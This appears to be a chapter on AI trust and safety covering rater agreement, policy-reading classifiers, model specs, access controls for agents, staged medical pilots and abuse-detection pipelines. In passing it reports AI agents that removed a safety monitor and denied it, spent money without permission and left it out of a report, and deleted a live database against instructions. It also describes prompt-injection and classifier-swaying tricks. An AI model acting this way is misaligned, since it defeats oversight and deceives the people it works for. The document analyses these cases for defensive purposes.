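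Each reviewer flags 10 percent of the items. If they chose items at random, both would flag the same item 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, and both would clear it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 82 percent. The observed agreement is 90 percent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raw counts show the same problem, since both reviewers flagged only 5 of the 15 items that at least one of them flagged.

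The drafter then reads the 10 disputed items. If seven of them are jokes about a friend who may or may not have agreed, the rule needs a sentence on what to assume when the friend's agreement is unknown. The drafter adds that sentence and repeats the test with new items and, if possible, new reviewers, because the original reviewers remember the argument. If the disputed items have nothing in common, the reviewers may be tired or badly trained, and a new sentence will not help.

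Kappa depends heavily on how common violations are in the sample. If the reviewers had both flagged 45 items, both cleared 45 and each flagged 5 alone, they would again agree on 90 percent, but the expected agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.8. A team should compare kappas only between samples with a similar share of violations. The estimate is also rough when violations are rare. For the original 100 items, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.33, so the true figure could be anywhere from poor to good. A high kappa also doesn't mean a rule is good, since two reviewers who correctly apply a bad rule will agree perfectly.

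### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns a rule from labelled examples, so when the rule changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain it. A newer kind reads the written policy each time it judges a text. OpenAI released two models of this kind in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page of software documentation from Mozilla.ai, describes one way to use them. The developer's policy becomes the system message, and the software adds a short instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. A policy team can then allow birthday roasts, for example, by editing a sentence in the policy.

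OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with other models, including Safety Reasoner, a policy-reading classifier that the company uses internally. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
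| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safeguard training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

For the first column, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted its answer on a text as correct only if it matched the agreed label under every policy. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would get all five right on only about 47 percent of texts, if its errors were independent. The F1 score combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum. A filter with 50 percent precision and 80 percent recall has an F1 of about 62 percent. ToxicChat is a public collection of messages that users sent to a chatbot.

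On these numbers, the small models are useful but make many mistakes, and a company that relied on them alone to suspend accounts would punish innocent people. The results are over a year old, so newer models may well do better. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* therefore recommends models that read a written policy when the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, when developers have too few examples to train one, or when good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

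Rereading a policy for every text is slow and takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes shows the user a reply before the check finishes.

OpenAI warns that the written reasoning that comes with each verdict can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in question. A reviewer handling an appeal should therefore not copy it into a notice to the user.

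Attackers may also add text meant to sway the classifier, such as ending an abusive message with "this text is SAFE". In one of OpenAI's tests, user messages were written to make the model say "access granted" against the system message. The larger safeguard model resisted 73 percent of the time and the smaller one 51 percent. The test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the rates for classification could differ.

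The same caution applies to languages. On general-knowledge questions, the larger model at its highest reasoning setting scored 85 percent in Spanish and 60 percent in Yoruba. Those questions don't measure how well the model recognises a threat in Yoruba, but a company with Yoruba-speaking users should check that.

### Detailed rules or the model's judgment

If a model can read a policy and reason about it, perhaps the policy can be shorter. A capable model might need only a few principles and could work out for itself how to handle a case like the birthday roast.

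In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI argues against going very far in replacing specific rules with a general instruction to be "helpful and safe". Its Spec has a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb, and a larger set of defaults that they can override. OpenAI concedes that some older rules only compensated for the weaknesses of earlier models. Those models had to be told to show their work on hard calculations, which newer ones do unprompted. But OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model still can't settle what "helpful and safe" should mean when people disagree about values. If the model had only that phrase to follow, it would decide which content to refuse, and the public would have no written rules to dispute. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation, and specific rules make its behaviour more predictable.

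OpenAI nevertheless gave general principles a larger role when it revised the Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on how the model should use context, such as earlier conversations. The company kept the chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them.

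One passage in the new Spec is directly relevant to the harassment rule. The model can tell a user that they may later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that guess as the user's decision.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that OpenAI's five values are still rules of action, while Anthropic stresses character, and that the October revision if anything widened the gap. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. A reviewer's guide would have the same defect if its only examples were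 death threats and friendly banter. Mowshowitz criticizes the text but does not test how models behave after training on it.

For a rule like the one on harassment, the model can use judgment in its replies, but the company needs detailed rules for penalties. If the model is too cautious about a birthday roast, the harm is small, and the user can explain the context in the next message. A user who loses an account needs to know which rule the company applied, and the person who hears the appeal needs a written rule to check the decision against.

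Neither approach guarantees good behaviour. A week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Meta's rules on conversations with children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). It defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." They listed as acceptable a reply that admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old.

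Meta's document barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms that indicated sexual desirability, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a further ban on describing sexual actions to a child during role play. The drafters had done much of what good drafting requires by writing definitions, setting limits and supplying examples close to those limits. Two reviewers using the guide might have reached a high kappa on these cases, because it plainly labeled an appalling reply acceptable.

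According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. It is unclear who wrote the passages on children or whether any of the approvers objected to them.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, after Reuters sent questions, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. If Stone's description is right, this was a serious case of drift, because the guide Meta's staff used to train the product contained a rule close to the opposite of the one in its policies.

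Meta left other passages that Reuters had questioned unchanged. The standards banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, which removes much of the ban. One example listed as acceptable was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow this, and distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. Companies therefore need to rethink social media moderation rules before applying them to chatbots.

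Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document, so outsiders could not check the new wording. It later went beyond deleting the passages and blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romantic subjects with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*.

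## Limiting who can use a system and what it can do

A usage policy prohibits certain actions. Access controls should make some of them impossible, or at least slow and traceable, even for someone who has never read the policy. These controls apply to customers, employees and, increasingly, AI agents, because an agent with a password can do whatever the password allows. Most of the controls, and most of the ways they fail, are older than chatbots.

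### Accounts

An account ties requests to somebody the company can warn, slow down or ban. If opening one takes only an email address, a banned user can be back within minutes. Requiring proof of identity makes returning harder, but everyone else has to give up some time and privacy, and people whose documents the checking service does not accept are shut out. Companies also tend to check identity only once, so if a thief later takes over the account, it still carries the original owner's verified name.

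Employee accounts need stricter controls because a single account may open thousands of people's records. McDonald's restaurants screen job applicants through McHire, a website with a chatbot built by the company Paradox.ai. In mid-2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into a McHire administrator's account because its username and password were both "123456". A second flaw let that account open the records of applicants it should not have had access to, potentially 64 million of them. Paradox.ai confirmed the problem in July 2025 and said the login belonged to a test account that nobody had used since 2019 and that the company should have closed. According to Paradox.ai, only the researchers got in, and they saw the personal details of five applicants.

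McHire did not ban default passwords, require a second login step, expire test accounts, or check that each account was allowed to access the record it requested. None of these controls involves language models. Wired reported that Carroll and Curry first looked for a way to manipulate the chatbot itself and found none, so a red team that tested only the chatbot's replies would have passed the product.

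### Age checks

The simplest age check asks for a date of birth, which stops only children who answer honestly. An identity document is much better evidence, but the company or its contractor then has to handle it. Some companies therefore estimate age first and ask for proof only when the estimate is low. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT in January 2026. Its software uses an account's behaviour to predict whether the user is under 18, and adults it wrongly classifies as minors can verify their age, for example with a selfie.

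Age estimates produce the same two kinds of error as a filter. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its software correctly identifies 90 percent of the minors but mistakes 5 percent of the adults for minors. It places 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in the restricted version and leaves 10,000 minors in the adult one. A third of the restricted users are adults, who must either prove their age or use a chatbot that declines to discuss things they are entitled to discuss.

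Children also get past age checks by using a parent's account or an older sibling's face. Even a perfect check only determines which version of the product a child receives. Meta's 2025 standards on romantic conversation would have applied even to a child the company had correctly identified as one.

### Limits on volume and money

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a minute or a day. It slows down anyone who needs to make many requests, such as a spammer or a person guessing passwords, and it stops a faulty agent from repeating the same step all night. It doesn't prevent a single harmful answer. Only the heaviest legitimate users notice the limit, such as a company that processes a year of documents over a weekend.

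Abusers get around a limit on each account by spreading requests over many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. A limit low enough to stop this would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

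Spending limits matter more now that agents can pay for things. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a user's account. The OECD incident monitor entry *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) points out that the service has no built-in loss limit and relies on users to control risk by setting limits on a subaccount. This can work well, since an agent that can reach only $200 of a user's deposit can lose only that much, but it doesn't protect users who never open the settings. A built-in limit would annoy some traders, because an agent that hits it halfway through a strategy may leave them worse off than if it had finished.

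A common mistake is to cap each payment without capping the total. An agent that may refund up to $50 without approval can still refund $50 a thousand times. The cap and the record of spending should also be kept where the agent can't change them. One of OpenAI's research agents spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

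### Capabilities reserved for vetted users

A security engineer looking for holes in an employer's software asks a model many of the same questions a criminal would. The head of Anthropic's Safeguards team wrote in a 2025 recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, that it is extremely hard to tell legitimate cybersecurity work from harmful attacks, and that biology and chemistry have similar problems. The team therefore wants to consider signals from the account alongside the prompt and the reply. Vetted access goes further by giving people who have shown who they are and what they do a model that refuses less than the public one.

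One such programme, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with an automated identity check. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who authenticate themselves as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. With the expansion, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security tasks than the early-2026 model it is based on. TestingCatalog reports that it can examine compiled software for malware and weaknesses without the source code.

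Individuals can apply by verifying their identity. Organisations have to supply more information, which may include their security capabilities, the defensive work they want to do, the workspace they will use, and anything else OpenAI needs to establish trust. Only approved staff may use the access, and only for internal work. A member may not resell the access, build it into a product for customers, or test systems that it neither owns nor has permission to test. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer that breaks these conditions must cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties as a result, and the usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

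A large bank can accept such terms more easily than a small security firm can. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, Citi and Cisco among the participants. It also mentions possible restrictions for customers with "zero data retention", meaning that OpenAI does not keep their requests. These customers often have good reasons for secrecy, but without records OpenAI can do little to check that an approved user is doing the work described in the application.

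The known results are mostly enrolment figures. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI plans to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Outsiders could judge the vetting only if they knew how many approved users abused their access and how many honest defenders OpenAI turned away. OpenAI writes on its application form that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

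Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, offering it only to invited companies and to organisations that maintain important software. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, so restricted access can be useful to defenders. But Bloomberg reported the same month that a small group of outsiders had reached the model through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If that report is right, the weak point was a supplier rather than an invited customer, so a vetting programme also has to cover every supplier with a login.

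OpenAI announced a special access programme for biology with GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered a less restricted model to selected customers in biodefence and the life sciences, after assessing their intended use and their biosafety and security controls. Evidence about applicants can be better than in cybersecurity, because a laboratory has premises, permits and a safety committee, while a competent hacker may have no credentials. The programme's results are harder to observe, because misuse would be very rare and would happen in a laboratory, where OpenAI has no logs.

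Vetting by one company also doesn't restrict models that anyone can download. A commenter on the Anthropic recruiting post estimated that these are about 6 to 12 months behind the best models. That delay is useful in cybersecurity if defenders use it to repair their software, but in biology there is often nothing comparable to repair.

### An agent that answers customer email

Once a user or an agent has logged in, permissions determine what each can access. For example, an online shoe shop might want an agent to answer customers' emails about deliveries and returns. The quickest way to set it up is to give it an employee's login, which lets it use everything the employee can. The table compares that access with what the job requires.

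| Permission requested | Permission needed | Worst outcome with the first | Worst outcome with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, send and delete mail in every company mailbox | Read the support queue and reply to the address that wrote | The agent forwards the finance director's mail to a stranger, or deletes the archive | One customer gets a wrong or offensive answer |
| Read and edit the whole customer database | Read the orders of the customer who wrote | Every customer's name and address leaks, or the agent overwrites them | One customer's orders go to somebody who has taken over that customer's email |
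| Refund any amount | Refund up to $50 an order and $1,000 a day in total | The agent empties the shop's account | The shop loses $1,000 before anyone looks |
| Read all shared files | Read the published help pages | A reply quotes a confidential contract | A reply quotes last year's returns policy |
| An employee's login | A separate login that expires and that staff can switch off | Logs blame the employee, and nobody can stop the agent without locking the employee out | The login expires on a Sunday and replies stop |

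The software around the model has to enforce the narrow permissions. If the shop only writes in the system instructions that the agent must never look up anyone but the sender, an email can contain text that the model treats as a newer instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. The lookup tool should instead take the sender's identity from the mail system and return only that customer's orders. Then even a successful injection can't make the tool return another customer's records. Email senders can be forged, so the mail system has to authenticate them, and a change of delivery address should require the customer to log in.

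Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The shop's agent has to read strangers' emails and customers' orders to do its job, so the shop has to restrict where the agent can send things. This is why the first row of the table allows replies only to the sender's address.

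Human staff pose a similar problem. The thieves who stole customer data from the exchange Coinbase in 2025 had bribed support staff, and the leak affected about 1 percent of monthly users. DL News describes another exchange that limits staff access to sensitive data unless the customer has contacted it first. The email agent could work the same way. Each incoming message would give it access to one customer's record until somebody closes the case.

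With these limits, a customer who writes from a new address about an old order has to wait for a person. If the shop gets 1,000 emails a day, and staff have to handle 150 of them because of the narrow permissions, at five minutes each, that takes twelve and a half hours of staff time every day. Somebody will suggest giving the agent a little more access. Each request is reasonable, but nobody gets a reminder to remove the access later.

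### Binance's internal AI tool

Thieves stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance on October 29, 2026, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), which quotes CNBC. Over several months, they had deceived staff with fake job interviews and taken control of an engineer's computer. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports, based on the company's investigation, that they used that computer in October to exploit an internal AI tool.

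Landymore's story only partly supports its headline, which blames "vibe coding" (having AI write software from plain descriptions). An employee who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded tampered software in June. Binance noticed, replaced the device and changed the relevant credentials, but by then the thieves had learned who worked on the wallet team.

The permissions seem more important. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, disclosed in late November that the company had loosened some of them during the year's push to adopt AI. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Yahoo Finance, adds that Yi He said overly broad access for internal AI tools may have contributed to the theft, though investigators have not settled the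 final technical cause. If that explanation holds, Binance made the shoe shop's mistake on a far larger scale by giving the tool more access than an engineer's task required, so whoever controlled the engineer's computer had that access too.

Binance already knew this principle. According to EconoTimes, the company's security has been guided since a breach in 2019 by a "zero-trust" framework, in which systems do not accept a request merely because it comes from inside the company. Binance has now rebuilt the AI tool and the affected wallet system, withdrawn the engineers' credentials, and promised to limit staff to the information their jobs require. It has also invited three outside firms to audit its security.

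Binance also tested its staff with simulated deception. Seven people failed, and InternetUA reports that Binance warned each of them that a second failure could get them fired. This may make people more careful, but some employee will eventually be fooled. Least privilege limits the damage when that happens.

### Separating tests from live systems

Developers usually try out changes on a separate test system with its own database and passwords, so that a bad command destroys only practice data. Running two systems costs money, and artificial data never includes all the oddities of real customers, so teams are tempted to copy real records into the test system or connect it to the live one. McHire had a related fault, an old test account that gave access to real applicants' records.

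In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had repeatedly told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code, but only in a chat, and the agent still had permission to change the production database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also began work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change the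 code. Separating the databases matters more, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

### Approval for irreversible actions

Some actions have to reach the live system, and the product can require a person's approval before taking them. Approval works best when it is rare and the person can see what will happen. "Delete 1,206 customer records from the live database?" would make most people stop, while "Run this command?" is a poor question for someone who cannot read the command.

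People tire of frequent permission requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of them. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But someone who has just approved fourteen requests is less likely to notice a problem with the fifteenth. Waiting for approval also defeats part of the purpose of an agent, which is to work while its owner does something else.

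Making an action reversible is often better than requiring approval for it. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, or the bank holds a large transfer for an hour, the agent can go ahead without asking and a person can still undo the mistake. A secret sent to a stranger or a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer can't be undone, so reviewers should focus on actions like these. For very large sums, two people should approve the transfer, using separate devices.

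### Who may change the system prompt

One employee with the right access can change a chatbot's system instructions at any time, and so change what it tells millions of people. Software companies normally require a second person to approve a change to the code, and they can apply the same rule to system instructions.

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. This was at least the second such episode. In February, an xAI executive had blamed an employee for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump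 of spreading misinformation.

Employees should not be able to skip the review of a prompt change, so the server that delivers the prompt should reject any version that a second person hasn't approved. xAI promised such checks in May, along with a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could notice changes, which helps only if the published prompts are the ones in use.

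Mandatory review slows urgent repairs, which is a drawback when a chatbot is giving dangerous answers at night. A sensible compromise is to let an on-call engineer restore an earlier approved version without review, but require review for any new version. The review must also cover the software that assembles the prompt. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, and xAI attributed this to a code update that had left old instructions active for 16 hours.

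### Utah's staged pilot

A company can also start with narrow permissions and widen them as evidence comes in. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's software issues initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is limited to adults in Utah without severe acne, and that the software can prescribe only topical treatments from a pre-approved list. With this restriction, no error or trick should lead it to prescribe an opioid.

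A physician's control loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions every day, after the software has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its software's recommendations in real cases. If disagreement is close to 4 percent, the physician would object to about four prescriptions in the first stage, in time to stop them, and about 20 in the second, after patients had received them. These prescriptions would not necessarily be errors, because two dermatologists may reasonably prefer different creams. Reviewing prescriptions afterward may be acceptable for a cream, since the patient can usually stop using it, but it would be much riskier for a drug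 whose first dose can do serious harm.

As with the loan app's tests, a record without errors would not rule out rare harms. A run of 100 correct prescriptions is compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent, and a run of 500 with about 0.6 percent. The stages are also defined by patient counts. A stricter design would set in advance the error rate at which the pilot returns to the previous stage.

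An earlier Utah pilot used similar stages. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a fault affects ten patients after the first 250 renewals, a 10 percent sample has about a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of missing all of them. Sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones, so the pilot also needs a way for patients and pharmacists to report problems.

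Physicians disagree about whether the stages are enough. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied to the letter a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and let the pilot continue. Nolla Health worked with the board before its own launch, and outside dermatologists reviewed the design. However, its chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, which makes that oversight less independent than it could be.

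The legal basis is uncertain too. The Utah Office of AI Policy can relax state rules for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the field, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal requirements, and asked whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review before anyone uses it.

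## Detecting abuse among ordinary use

Access controls keep out only some of the people who will abuse a product. The others have valid accounts, stay under the rate limits and look like any other customer until someone examines their requests. Companies find them with a detection pipeline, a series of checks in which each stage handles fewer cases than the one before and costs more per case.

### From a first signal to a report

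A prompt can show what a user wants even when the model refuses, and checking outputs can catch harmful responses to requests that looked harmless. The account's history shows whether the user asked once out of curiosity or tried forty wordings of the same refused request. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, combined with human review.

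OpenAI has described most of the steps for child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess in most of the world. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company checks uploads against a library of known images using hashes, which are digital fingerprints that software calculates from a file. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that a perceptual hash still matches after someone has resized or compressed the image. Hash matching takes little computation, and it is seldom wrong because people have already verified the images in the library. But it can't recognise new images, which image generators can keep producing.

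A classifier therefore estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. In 2025 OpenAI used one made by Thorn, a nonprofit. OpenAI also runs classifiers that take the conversation into account, because some users upload an image of abuse and ask for a written description of it, or use it in a role play.

Human experts review only what a classifier has flagged. OpenAI bans the account behind any such upload or request and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline reporting hub. If the abuse seems to be continuing, staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report. When the user came through another firm's app, OpenAI notifies that firm, and bans the firm too if it fails to stop a persistent pattern. Investigators also look for banned users who return under new accounts.

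A report is most useful to the police if it helps them identify somebody. OpenAI recommends including as much information as possible, such as IP addresses and device identifiers, and keeping the underlying records in case investigators ask for them. It also advises developers to decide in advance who reviews cases, who handles urgent ones and who may act against a user. US law requires companies to report this material, but with most other threats a company must decide whether to call the police.

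Some responses are milder than a ban. In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find abusive material and point the user towards help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the company also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

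Confirmed cases then become training examples for the next version of the classifier, but abuse that no filter flagged and no victim reported never enters the training data.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a month and 1,000 of them are harmful (the numbers are invented). A classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

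A second, more expensive model then reads only the flagged conversations. It recognises 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first model | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both models | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

At five minutes a case, reviewing everything the first model flags would take about 8,400 hours, or more than fifty full-time staff. Reviewing the cases left after the second model would take about 155 hours, which one person could nearly manage in a month. The second model is also affordable because it runs on only one conversation in a thousand. Even if it cost a thousand times as much per conversation as the first, it would only double the total bill.

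The calculation assumes that the two models err independently, and they probably don't. A murder scene by a crime novelist contains much of what either model flags, so the second model is more likely than average to wrongly flag a conversation that the first wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent of these harmless conversations instead of 1 percent, about 10,000 would still be flagged and precision would fall to roughly 8 percent. The loan app's three checks have the same weakness.

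The two models together also miss 145 harmful conversations, scattered among nearly 100 million others, or about one in 690,000. Someone who read 10,000 of those conversations at random would have about a 1.4 percent chance of finding a harmful one. At base rates this low, a company can't measure recall by sampling. It has to rely on planted test cases, complaints, and tips from other companies and the police, all of which give a skewed picture of what the filters miss.

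Account history helps with the false alarms. If errors fall at random, an honest user who has 50 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag at the first model's error rate, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more. Errors won't be random for some users, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses all week and may collect a dozen flags. Several flags on one account are therefore a good reason for someone to read the conversations, but not for an automatic ban.

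### A cheap filter and an expensive one at DoorDash

DoorDash, the American food delivery company, has published an unusually detailed description of its two-stage system for screening messages between customers and drivers, in an engineering blog post called *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025). In a conference talk of the same name, published in August 2026, Pereira reports that the system handles more than 4 million chat messages a day, 400,000 calls and 200,000 images.

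DoorDash's business staff first suggested sending every message to a large language model. Each call took 2 to 10 seconds on average, which was too slow for a chat about a delivery, and DoorDash would have had to pay for 4 million calls a day. The engineers instead began by measuring how many messages were unsafe, and found a small single-digit percentage. That is far more than one in 100,000, which makes DoorDash's problem much easier. If 2 percent of messages were unsafe, the first classifier in the example above would have a precision of about 95 percent.

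The first version of DoorDash's moderation system had three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90 percent of messages. A fast language model examined the rest and sent only 0.2 percent of all messages to a slower, more precise one. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million data points to train a small model of its own, which replaced the first two layers. This model scores each message from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and messages above 0.5 go to the precise language model.

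In the 2025 version, the precise model scored profanity, threats and sexual content from 0 to 5. Pereira recommends scores over yes-or-no answers because people disagree about what "unsafe" means, and because staff can move a threshold later without rebuilding the system. Scores also let DoorDash match its response to the offence. It censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, but blocks an insulting message. After a threat, it also offers the other person a free cancellation. In the most severe cases, DoorDash cancels the order and warns the offender.

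The published figures do not fully agree. In the 2025 post, the small model handled 99.8 percent of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 a day for the language model. In the talk, the share passed on was "less than 10%", which could be anything up to 400,000 a day. And if even 1 percent of messages were unsafe, a first stage that passed on only 0.2 percent would miss most of them. Perhaps DoorDash changed the threshold between the post and the talk, or counted different things as unsafe.

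The main result is that incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly half, though the 2025 post limits this claim to incidents of low and medium severity. The before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes at DoorDash may account for part of the drop. The result is still more informative than an accuracy score because it measures what happened to customers and drivers.

The talk also describes what the system missed. The first training set came from complaints, and people complain only about the worst messages. The model learned to separate terrible messages from fine ones but was poor at judging anything in between, so the team used a slower moderation service to label messages in the middle of the range. Later, the small model kept clearing abusive messages that used abbreviations, so they never reached the language model, which might have understood them. DoorDash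 learned of the gap when its safety staff passed on cases that had reached customers. It then collected enough examples to retrain the small model, which was on its ninth version by the time of the talk.

Voice calls need a different design because the listener has already heard an insult by the time the software transcribes it, so DoorDash can only end the call and cancel the order. When it introduced voice detection, DoorDash ran the system on all calls but took no automatic action until people had reviewed the flagged ones and adjusted the thresholds. It had also tested an image filter for two weeks, with people checking the flagged images and a sample of unflagged ones, and rejected the filter because it raised too many false alarms.

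### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own image classifier for child sexual abuse material, along with the ChatGPT warnings and other measures it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier is free for approved organisations and also signals whether an image may be AI-generated.

Classifiers for child sexual abuse material are legally awkward to build. OpenAI points out that red-teaming a model with this material is illegal in the United States, even with simulated examples. Some developers avoid the problem by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* warns that this method can miss abuse when the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. OpenAI instead worked with NCMEC, which allowed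 it to train and test its classifier on restricted data from past cases.

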